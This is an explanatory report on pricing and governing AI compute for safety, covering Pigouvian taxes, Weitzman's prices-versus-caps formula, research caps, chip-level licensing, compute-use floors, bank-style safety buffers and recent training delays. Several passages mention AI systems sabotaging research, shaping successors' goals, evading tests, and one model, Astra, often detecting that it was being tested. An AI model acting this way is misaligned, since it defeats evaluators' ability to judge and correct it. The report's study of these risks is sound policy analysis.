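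## Whether the cost of compute should rise steeply

A steep price curve needs a justification if people will pay real money under it, and economists usually look for one in the harm an activity does to others. In 1920, Arthur Pigou argued that markets fail when part of an activity's cost falls on outsiders. A factory that pays for its coal but not for its smoke will burn too much coal, and his remedy was a tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the standard rule that the tax rate should roughly equal the marginal external cost, which is the harm one more unit of the activity does to other people.

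### A price as steep as the harm

Under Pigou's rule, the tax on each additional unit should rise only as fast as the harm that unit causes. If every watt-hour from a power station causes the same pollution, the millionth should be taxed at the same rate as the first. Under this flat rate, a company that uses a thousand times as much electricity already pays a thousand times as much tax. A rate that rises with size makes sense only if the harm per unit rises too, as it would if very large training runs gave models dangerous abilities that smaller models lack.

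A single request usually carries only a chance of harm, so the charge would be the probability of harm times the damage. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of enabling a $10 million fraud would cost an extra $10, and one a hundred times as likely to enable it would cost an extra $1,000. The charge for this fraud could never exceed $10 million, because a probability can't exceed one. Davis's exponential has no such ceiling, and it would be the right price only if expected harm rose tenfold with every 1.24 units of distance, which nobody has shown.

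The starting price matters as much as the slope. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, a 3,000-token answer costs 12 cents. Davis's curve would raise that to $31 at a distance of 3 and about $1,260 at a distance of 5. A price of $31 would deter a student with an odd but harmless question, but even $1,260 wouldn't deter a criminal who expected to steal a million dollars.

Catastrophes are even harder to price. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of catastrophes inherently speculative, so a regulator that followed Pigou's rule would be guessing both how high the charge should be and how steeply it should rise.

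### When a cap beats a price

A regulator also rarely knows what compute is worth to the companies that buy it. Prices and caps then go wrong in different ways, and Weitzman gave a formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

The formula applies to something the regulator wants more of, so Weitzman analysed clean air instead of pollution. The equivalent for compute is restraint. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit of restraint (the harm avoided), and it is negative because the first units a company gives up are the most harmful. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost of restraint (the value companies give up), and it is positive. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. *Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023) explains that the formula treats both curves as straight lines near the expected best amount.

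A positive Δ favours a price and a negative one favours a cap. In terms of slopes, prices are better when the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and caps are better when it is steeper (Weitzman 2018, *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*).

Suppose a company already uses *q* units of compute, and the regulator expects the next unit to be worth 140 − *q* million dollars to the company. The true value is 20 million higher or lower, with equal probability. The harm from compute could be smooth or steep. In the smooth case, the next unit does 65 + *q*/4 million dollars of harm. In the steep case, the first 40 units do no harm, and after that the next unit does 4(*q* − 40) million. In both cases, the expected best amount is 60 units, where the expected value and the harm of the next unit both equal 80 million. The regulator can therefore set a tax of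 80 million dollars per unit or a cap of 60 units.

| | Smooth harm | Steep harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount if compute is worth more than expected | 76 | 64 |
| Best amount if it is worth less | 44 | 56 |
| Amount used under the tax | 80 or 40 | 80 or 40 |
| Amount used under the cap | 60 | 60 |
| Loss under the tax, $ million | 10 | 640 |
| Loss under the cap, $ million | 160 | 40 |

With smooth harm, the best amount depends mostly on what the compute is worth, which the company knows and the regulator doesn't. The tax lets the company act on that knowledge. With steep harm, the best amount hardly moves, and a tax that lets the company use 80 units does a lot of damage. The formula gives the same differences when σ² is 400 and C″ is 1, since Δ is 150 for a B″ of −0.25 and −600 for a B″ of −4.

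Climate change is the standard real example of smooth harm. Weitzman notes that the carbon dioxide emitted over five or ten years is a tiny fraction of what is already in the air, so one more tonne does about the same damage whatever the year's total, which strongly favours a tax. The same reasoning supports a flat charge for the carbon emissions of AI.

A rising price can beat both options. If the company in the steep case paid 4(*q* − 40) for its next unit, it would stop at 64 units when compute was worth more and at 56 when it was worth less, with no loss either way. Weitzman mentions schedules and two-tiered prices of this kind in his original paper, but sets them aside to compare two simple instruments. He later pointed out that a combination, such as a price with a floor and ceiling on quantity, must do better than either alone, because a pure price and a pure cap are both special cases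 of it.

This is the best theoretical argument for escalating the cost of compute, but it holds only if the regulator knows the harm curve and the harm depends on how much one company uses. If the harm depends on everyone's total use, the next unit does the same harm whoever buys it, so a small company should pay the same rate as a large one. Charging large companies more would then only encourage them to split up.

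### Calero's cap and tax on research compute

Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a combination for AI developers. He isn't sure that slowing AI down is or ever will be desirable, but he wants governments to prepare the tools. He would restrict research and development in three ways:

- A hard cap on the compute each company can use for research in a year.
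- A progressive tax below the cap, starting at a level high enough to exempt small companies.
- A cap on any single training run, so that a company can't put its whole research allowance into one huge model.

Calero targets research because most improvements in algorithms come from it. He writes that the final training run accounts for only about a tenth of research compute, though that figure comes mainly from an estimate for one lab in one year. A limit on final training runs alone would not cover the other nine-tenths.

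He chooses the instrument according to how each harm arises, much as one would using Weitzman's formula. He uses the caps for loss of control over an AI system and for its use in a catastrophic attack, because these either happen or don't. He uses the tax for wider social harms, which grow more smoothly and give people time to adapt.

The argument for the caps is weaker if nobody knows where the danger starts. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 100 units of compute. Each unit then adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, or $10 billion of expected harm. This harm per unit is very high but constant, so sudden harm with an unknown threshold looks like smooth harm in Weitzman's formula. The formula favours a cap when the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. Calero argues for a cap even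 under uncertainty, because slower growth gives testers time to notice a dangerous ability as it emerges.

A cap is also easier to set and enforce. To prevent all training runs above 10^27 FLOP with a tax, a government would have to guess what the richest developer would pay. Weitzman observed that prices work less well than limits when a regulator can cheaply check whether someone has passed a limit but can't measure the exact amount. A cloud provider is in a similar position, because its billing records give only a ceiling on what a customer computed. However, a tax lets the most valuable work continue and gives industry more certainty about costs.

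Calero is also concerned about what he calls overhang. While a limit holds AI back, chips and algorithms keep improving, which widens the gap between what developers have built and what they could build. Suppose a model at the limit costs $1 billion to train, and every year the price of compute halves and better algorithms halve the compute needed. After two years, the same model would cost about $63 million. Many more companies and countries could then afford to reach the limit, and each would gain more by breaking it. If the government suddenly lifted the limit, progress would be faster than if there had never been one.

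Calero wants limits that rise gradually and last through the "critical window", the period when AI is close enough to a dangerous ability for preparation to be most useful. A short restriction that ended before the window could leave less time inside it. A tax relieves some of the pressure by itself, because companies become willing to pay more as AI becomes more valuable. But this also means the tax slows them less over time, so the government would have to keep raising the rate.

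Companies could evade the scheme by describing research as customer service or by dividing themselves into several firms. To detect the first, Calero suggests subtracting the compute a company uses for inference from all the compute it owns, although a dishonest company could overstate its inference. The cap on single training runs helps because a huge training job is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

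### Taxing training instead of calls

Zvi Mowshowitz made an earlier case for a steep tax in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who had proposed a small tax on every language model call to discourage people from running models in automatic loops.

Mowshowitz objected that a fixed tax per call would push people towards more powerful models. Suppose a small model does a job in ten calls at 0.1 cents each, and a large model does it in one call for 5 cents. The small model costs 1 cent in total. With a tax of 1 cent per call, the small model costs 11 cents and the large one 6. People would also write longer prompts and pack more work into each call. If there has to be a tax on use, he would make it proportional to compute.

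He preferred to tax training runs, at a rate that grows faster than the model's size, compute and data. Suppose the tax rose with the square of compute, from $10 million on a run of 10^26 FLOP to $1 billion on a run of 10^27. Ten runs of 10^26 would use as much compute as the larger run but incur only $100 million in tax. Splitting training this way may serve the tax's purpose, because ten separate models are probably less dangerous than one trained with ten times the compute, whereas splitting a request on an office gateway to lower its price defeats the purpose of the pricing. The tax would have to cover all the training a model receives, or developers would train one large model in ten stages to reduce their tax.

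A tax on training alone also misses the compute that models use to reason, which is a bigger gap now than when Mowshowitz wrote. His point about falling prices still holds. If the price of compute halves every year, the drop cancels out a 10% tax in about seven weeks. Even a tax that doubled the price would delay buyers by only a year. To have a lasting effect, a tax has to make up a large part of the total cost.

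### Whether dearer compute makes AI safer

Developers need compute for safety work too, so slowing progress doesn't automatically make it safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this trade-off as a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The "safety tax" in the paper's subtitle is the performance a developer gives up to be safe, not a government tax.

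For each developer, performance *p* and safety *s* depend on the compute spent on each:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *s* is its odds of avoiding a disaster. The exponents α and β describe how fast safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ describes how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more powerful. If the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely only when:

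θ > α/β

Suppose a price rise makes a developer halve its spending on both safety and capability. Safety then changes by a factor of 0.5^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the factor is 1.19, so odds of 9 to 1 against disaster improve to 10.7 to 1. This happens because weaker systems are so much easier to make safe that developers can manage with less safety work. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is 0.84 and the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1, because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of building weaker systems.

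Jensen and colleagues checked their results numerically at many points but did not prove them. They also give no estimate of θ for real AI systems, so their model shows what the effect of a compute tax depends on, but not whether the tax would help.

Another problem with a progressive tax is that it costs the leading developer more than its rivals. In the model, safety tends to be lower when competitors are evenly matched, since each has more reason to cut corners. When safety gets much harder to achieve as performance rises, a modest discount does more good if it goes to the more productive developer. A progressive tax does roughly the opposite. Calero acknowledges a similar weakness in his company caps, which restrict only the leaders and let the others catch up. In the model, however, helping the less productive developer is better when θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster.

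Jensen concludes, in his website's summary of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks attaching conditions would probably be much better, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. Calero would similarly raise a company's research cap if regulators approved its plan for managing the risks of faster progress. Both schemes give developers more compute for doing safety work, which a tax on size or distance doesn't reward.

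A tax on compute may also slow research less than it seems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period of rapid progress in which total compute doubles every six months and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. If a tax halved research compute throughout, the period would lengthen only to about 22 months. The extra months would let safety knowledge accumulate, but they would also prolong exposure to systems that are already dangerous. Gan also cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the size of the risks.

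### Escalating prices elsewhere

Steep prices have been used for longer outside AI. The blockchain Ethereum charges people for computation on a shared network, and since 2021 its base fee has adjusted automatically, rising by up to 12.5% after a block of transactions that is larger than the target and falling after a smaller one. With a new block every 12 seconds, five minutes of full blocks would raise the fee about 19-fold. Each block also has a maximum size, whatever the fee, so Ethereum combines a steep price with a hard cap.

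The fee is a price for congestion, which the network can measure exactly and respond to within seconds. Weitzman's comparison assumes that a regulator must keep its decision for some time, a problem Ethereum largely avoids. But its fee gives priority to whoever will pay most. When the company behind a planned virtual world called Otherside sold plots of land in 2022, buyers paid more than $100 million in fees within hours, and everyone else's transactions became more expensive.

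Email spam is a closer parallel to misuse. Several researchers proposed making a sender's computer solve a puzzle before each message, which would take little work for one email but too much for someone sending millions. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton tested the idea in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, both with and without spammers using hijacked computers, and compared the results with records from a large internet provider. A puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also have prevented a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

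The same problem arises whenever attackers can pay as easily as honest users, or can make someone else pay. When an attacker uses a stolen API key, for example, the key's owner gets the bill. Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that the puzzle should depend on the sender's reputation, with easy puzzles for trusted senders and hard ones for suspicious senders. This resembles pricing by distance from a trusted baseline, and it depends just as heavily on telling the two groups apart.

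Another weakness of rising prices is that people can respond to their average price instead of the price of the next unit. Many power companies charge more per unit as a household's monthly use rises. Koichiro Ito, in *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?* (2014), found this response by comparing homes on either side of a border between two companies in southern California. If the first 500 kilowatt-hours cost 10 cents each and the rest cost 30, a household that uses 600 pays $80, an average of about 13 cents each. It behaves as if the next unit cost 13 cents instead of 30. Ito found that, as a result, the tiered price failed to save electricity as intended.

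Employees who get a monthly AI bill would probably respond similarly. A gateway could avoid some of this by showing the price of each request before it runs. Software that chooses between models could account for the marginal price every time, so a steep price may work better on automated agents than on people.

### Taxes meant for revenue or jobs

Most proposals to tax AI have little to do with dangerous requests. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, tokens, robots and layoffs, among others. Their aims include raising revenue, protecting jobs, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on nearby communities, and limiting the power of large companies. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (Gordon and Patel) criticises lawmakers for debating which tax to use before deciding what it should achieve.

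The aim of the tax matters because a government that needs money wants people to keep buying what it taxes, whereas a safety tax that worked perfectly would stop the dangerous activity and raise nothing from it.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax on economic grounds. They worry that automation will shrink the wages that governments rely on for most of their revenue. Their tax would be a percentage of the price of tokens, paid to the government of the country where the customer is. At a rate of 10%, a $1 purchase would raise 10 cents. The tax would cover AI services sold to final consumers but not those sold between businesses, and it would exempt smaller AI companies.

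Those exemptions may be sensible for raising revenue, but they aren't based on danger. A 10% tax would add 1.2 cents to a 12-cent answer whether or not the answer was harmful. A tax on sales also wouldn't cover a developer's own research. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier lab, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers.

The choice between taxing tokens and taxing FLOP also depends on the aim. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens because a more efficient model might produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the FLOP. Those tokens would replace as much human work as before, but a FLOP tax would raise half as much revenue. For safety, neither unit is clearly better, since greater efficiency can make a dangerous ability cheaper under either tax. Tokens are also hard to define in law. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are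 Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes an economist who asks how anyone would identify a single token.

Economists who want AI to spread tend to oppose taxing the hardware. Brookings' *Future tax policy* favours taxes on AI services bought by consumers and warns that compute taxes would discourage the building of data centres. Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, distinguishes a tax on the stock of chips and data centres from a tax on their use, and advises anyone who cares about output to avoid a compute tax. Calero intends the tax to slow investment in frontier research, so discouraging investment counts against it only if the risks are small or the tax also hits harmless uses.

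Calero rejects a flat token tax as a safety measure, because catastrophic risks come mostly from more capable models rather than from wider use of existing ones. To slow job losses, he tentatively suggests a tax on use that rises with a model's capability. He would drop it if the most capable models turned out not to replace workers, and he admits that capability is hard to measure.

### Buying risk, deterring research and moving abroad

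Any price lets those with enough money carry on. Faivre and Cen note that companies may treat a tax as a fee for continuing harmful conduct, or even as a moral licence. A tax on ordinary pollution should work as a fee, because a company that gains more than the harm it causes can pay for that harm and still profit. But a fee doesn't work for harm that money can't repair. Calero adds that the companies willing to pay most may be those doing the riskiest work, such as using AI to speed up AI research. His hard cap avoids this problem because no payment lifts it. For individual requests, a provider can likewise refuse to sell some kinds of access at any price, as OpenAI does with its security tools.

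A price is an even weaker defence when a single cheap request could do enormous harm. To deter someone who wanted instructions for a biological weapon, the charge might have to run into millions of dollars. A governor that could recognise the request well enough to charge that much could refuse it instead. Prices are more useful when the harm depends on volume. At one cent per message, an ordinary user would pay 20 cents for 20 messages, while the operator of the botnet whose costs Puri estimated would pay up to $1,000 for its 100,000 posts. That might stop a barely profitable scam, but not a well-funded political campaign.

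Steep prices can also penalise valuable research for being unfamiliar. A biologist working on a neglected disease may send requests that differ greatly from the baseline. Pigou's theory covers benefits to outsiders as well as harms, and new knowledge is a standard example of such a benefit, so the right charge for this research could be lower than for routine work.

Having a specialist review a request could often cost less than the price charged for it. If the specialist is paid $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to read the request, the review costs $25. On Davis's curve, the 12-cent answer would cost more than that at any distance above about 2.9. The governor would also learn from the review whether the request was harmful. A reviewer can't read millions of requests a day, though, so an operator would still need an automatic filter to select which ones to review.

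The last objection is that AI companies would move abroad. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) argues that a compute tax would drive investment abroad and do little to protect workers. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative companies tend to move to countries with lower taxes. A progressive rate would make this worse, because the largest developers would pay the most and can best afford to build data centres elsewhere. If a tax doubled the cost of a $1 billion training run, moving that run abroad would avoid $1 billion in tax.

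A tax at the point of sale is harder to escape, because customers stay where they are. Irwin and colleagues rely on this for their token tax, and suggest that countries introduce it together to resist pressure from the United States and China. But companies can avoid it by running open models on their own machines. Calero points out that open models therefore limit how high any tax on use can go.

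For a safety tax, where the research takes place matters more than where the customers are, and a country that taxes research when others don't may lose it to them. Calero thinks such limits would require either an international agreement or a wide enough American lead over China for the United States to act alone. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, studied pollution that crosses borders and found that each jurisdiction's best choice between a price and a quantity still follows the original formula if the jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent. That result doesn't solve the problem of companies moving their research abroad.

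Mowshowitz expects tax havens to undermine a tax on use, particularly if the tax becomes the main cost of running AI. He considers a training tax easier to enforce because large training runs are easier to find, and because officials can check whether the developer of any model in use paid the tax. A government could apply that check to foreign models sold in its own market, but not to a model that a developer trained abroad and kept for its own research.

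## Comparison with other ways of governing compute

A government can't tax a model that a developer trains abroad and keeps for its own research, but a rule built into the chips could still restrict it. Other alternatives to tiers and rising prices would set how AI companies divide their compute, require more testing as risk grows, or delay training. Because these schemes act on such different things, the easiest way to compare them is to follow one request through them all.

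### A training run on 512 chips

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model of 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. It rents 512 H100 chips from a cloud company. At 40% of their listed speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the run takes:

10^24 / (512 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9 million seconds ≈ 57 days

Together, the chips have a total processing performance of 512 × 15,832, or about 8.1 million TPP. If each draws 900 watts, including its share of the server's power, the run uses about 630 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental costs about $1.4 million.

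Most of the schemes covered so far would let this run through:

| Scheme | Response to the run |
|---|---|
| Davis's governor | Denies it unless the operator has budgeted 630 megawatt-hours |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Ask nothing, because 512 chips are far below frontier scale |
| EU AI Act | Requires documentation if the model is general-purpose and reaches the European market |
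| California, New York and Illinois | Ask nothing, because the run is 1% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold |
| US test of 12 million TPP | Requires a licence only if the data centre is abroad, the start-up is from a covered country, and other covered companies already rent at least 246 H100s there |
| Tax that rises with the square of compute, from $10 million at 10^26 FLOP | Charges $1,000 |

The revoked US executive order would have required the start-up to report this run if it trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reporting threshold for such models was 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of this run's compute.

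### Rules inside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data and sign statements about the work. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

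The device would measure a training run with signed receipts. Each guarantee processor would record how many operations went into an intermediate result and send that record with the result. In the example, each of the 512 chips would account for about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The devices would add up the receipts and issue a statement such as "this model took less than 10^25 FLOP". A European regulator could then confirm that the start-up was below the AI Act's upper level without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design. The receipts would be more precise than a cloud company's billing records, but a developer could still disguise outside compute as training data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable.

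The owner could use the device only to prove things to others, or the device could enforce rules. With enforcement, the chips would in effect have tiers:

- **Baseline rules** would always allow some work, even if a licence had expired. Small clusters could qualify if the devices confirmed the number of chips and if the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to form part of a larger one.
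- **Pre-approved workloads** would run on clusters of any size. An authority could sign a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.
- **Operating licences** would cover everything else. An authority might grant one after an audit, for a limited time, and could stop the work by refusing to renew it. This is more reliable than sending a "stop" signal, which the chip's owner could block.

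Petrie and colleagues don't specify how many chips count as a small cluster. They would exempt clusters too small to do anything highly dangerous, or so small that criminals could easily get as much unrestricted compute elsewhere. The start-up would need a licence if the limit were 100 chips, but if it were 1,000, the start-up would only have to prove how its cluster was connected. With a 30-day licence, it would have to renew once during the 57-day run, and a late renewal could stop the training. Pre-approval would be more useful once the model was finished, because customers could then run the signed version without licences of their own.

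Such an approval could turn out to be a mistake, since people may discover a model's dangerous uses long after its release. The baseline rules would also be hard to correct, because nobody could reliably force owners to install a new version. The other rules would be easier to update, for instance if devices stopped working unless the owner installed new firmware every three months. The authorities could then change a compute threshold as algorithms improved.

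A chip can't detect whether a model that finds software flaws is helping someone repair or exploit them. A developer could also get around limits on model size by training several smaller models and combining them, although Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to be less capable.

Whoever signs the rules would have considerable power over everyone else's computers. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve each change, but a state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones. They estimate that an agreement would be stable if a defector had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. If losing is worth nothing, those figures are roughly the break-even point:

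0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

A state that valued dominance at twice the agreement would therefore have good reason to defect.

The main practical problem is that nobody has built the full device, and Petrie and colleagues expect the security it needs to take several years to develop. The start-up's rented H100s couldn't enforce these rules today. A rougher version could be ready sooner. It would use a custom network card to monitor a whole server, and locks, seals and cameras to protect it.

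Verifying a chip's approximate location takes much less hardware than using the chip to assess a training run, so location checks could help enforce export rules much sooner. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from that computer, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

### Floors on how companies use compute

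Auditors could instead enforce limits on how companies use their compute, which would not require new chips. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies recently signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published several designs for such tools in *How to pace the US frontier*. The main one would require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for training and for research into more capable models. Raising the 70% minimum to 100% would amount to a pause, since companies would have no compute left for training.

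The publication requirement addresses a problem with any subsidy for safety research. Regulators can't easily distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, and many projects do both. A company that has to publish its code and results pays for any advance in capability while its competitors share the benefit, so it has little reason to pass off capability work as safety research. But it also has a reason to keep its best code out of the safety experiments, which could make the experiments less relevant to its real models. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a floor of about 5%, allow exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and raise the floor once the system worked.

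A company could also abuse the 70% floor. It might sell model access to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back, or it might train on its customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both, and auditors with the same access as employees would check how the company used its chips.

AI Futures Project modelled the effect of introducing these floors once AI could fully automate software engineering. The modellers assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would. In the model, the floors slow progress towards more powerful systems, but most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The modellers would prefer to gain that time later, when AI systems are more dangerous and could also do more of the safety research.

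A rough calculation suggests how large the slowdown could be. If the 73% of compute spending that Gan's example lab didn't devote to paying customers were all capability research, and the pace of research rose with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a cut to the equivalent of 10% would reduce the pace to:

√(10/73) ≈ 37%

The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because some of the 73% must already go to safety work and free users.

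A percentage also becomes less restrictive as a company buys more chips. If its compute doubled every six months, after two years its 5% allowance would equal 80% of its original total. AI Futures Project would have the government measure new models' capabilities and adjust the floors. This would help only if the measurements kept up and companies didn't make their models underperform.

The start-up would be exempt, because the floors apply only to frontier companies. If they did apply, the start-up could use only 5% of its 512 chips for training, or about 25, and the 57-day run would take more than three years. A frontier company with 100,000 H100s could do the same run with about a tenth of its 5% allowance.

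Another option in the proposal would restrict the tools of AI research instead. Companies could use a model to automate research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. Compared with the floors, this rule would allow faster progress at first and slow it more later, which is closer to what the modellers want. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

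What AI Futures Project would ideally limit is the risk itself. In its example, outside assessors allow each of three frontier companies about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If the risks are independent, the total after 17 months is:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The forecasters stress that they are highly uncertain and chose the numbers only for illustration. In the example, the assessors put the risk at 75% at full speed and think the United States could reduce it to around 40% while staying ahead of China. American aviation rules, by contrast, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. If caution stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same 1% monthly limit would permit a total risk of about 60%, so a slower schedule would need a stricter limit. Nobody yet knows how to measure the monthly risk with anything like this precision.

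### Buffers on the model of bank regulation

Bank regulators have a similar problem, because they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets but can only estimate the risk. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes applying this approach to models that AI companies use internally, often before anyone outside has access. Riskier models would need larger "safety buffers" of testing, audits and restrictions.

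The first measure, effective compute-at-risk, is:

training compute × autonomy × reach

Scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. The second measure counts hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to hours from independent testers with deep access. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

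Mehta works through an invented research agent called Model X, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. About 400 researchers use it, and it can write to software that the company's products depend on. Its autonomy is probably 0.70 but could be as high as 0.85, and its reach is probably 0.15 but could be as high as 0.25. The best estimate of compute-at-risk is 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta uses the upper values instead, so that companies gain nothing by withholding information:

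3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

| Measure | Model X | Illustrative limit for the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | Top tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| Weighted red-team hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The company must therefore restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the shared software until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools in the meantime. The company must also arrange an independent evaluation.

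Full disclosure of the tools the agent can use would not be enough to move Model X out of the top tier, although Mehta blames its place there on the company's partial disclosure. If autonomy were exactly 0.70 but reach could still be 0.25, the result would be 5.25 × 10^25, which is still in the top tier. Uncertainty about reach matters more in this example, because if the company proved that reach was exactly 0.15, the result would fall to about 3.8 × 10^25 even with autonomy at 0.85.

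The weights in the testing formula are placeholders, but they give companies a reason to let outsiders look inside their models. The company's own team spent 1,200 hours testing Model X, which count as 360 because the team isn't independent. A national AI safety institute spent 80 hours, which count as 32 because it had limited access. The company is still 412 weighted hours short. It could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, 1,030 from the institute with the same limited access, or 412 from the institute with full access.

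These buffers also place an escalating burden on the company, but in testing and lost flexibility instead of money. That seems better than a tax on distance from the baseline, because the testing produces information about whether the model is dangerous.

The start-up's training run would trigger nothing, because the buffers apply only to models in internal use. Even if the finished model had the highest possible autonomy and reach, its compute-at-risk would be only 10^24, a fiftieth of the top tier's threshold. A small model with dangerous knowledge of biology would score equally low. Mehta partly addresses this with a separate trigger that tightens controls immediately if a model crosses a preset danger threshold on a capability test.

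The relative scale causes another problem. Suppose a rival built an agent so autonomous that Model X's score fell from 0.70 to 0.35. Model X's compute-at-risk would halve, even though the model was as dangerous as before. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, but a fixed scale would be safer for judging an individual model.

The strongest part of Mehta's plan addresses risks that no single company can see. A government coordinator would receive reports from every lab and notice, for example, if the same way of bypassing safeguards worked at two of them. Buffers would also tighten when the industry as a whole was advancing unusually fast. A threshold for individual training runs can't detect weaknesses shared across labs or respond to the industry's overall pace.

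Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks do. Bank regulators now require a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard calculation, and Mehta wants similar standard tables for autonomy and reach. A central bank can lend to failing banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for an AI system that has escaped control. Mehta reports no trials and acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance.

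### Pauses and delays

A company can slow down without waiting for any of these systems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He still opposes a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

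The delay will probably make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Such a small effect is plausible when one company postpones one stage of its work while its smaller-scale research and its rivals' training continue. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Both views can be right, since Anthropic can lose much of its lead while the industry as a whole is hardly affected.

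Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. But the post also offers some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in an October share filing that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk.

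Anthropic is also experimenting with a shorter version of the nine-month rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. The AI Futures Project's design would have outside auditors check this.

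OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks, to improve security and run more tests, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, partly because it often detected that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it anyway. 80,000 Hours attributes such decisions to competition, since each week of delay gives rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic increases this pressure by racing to the front to set an example, and that it could also set one from second place.

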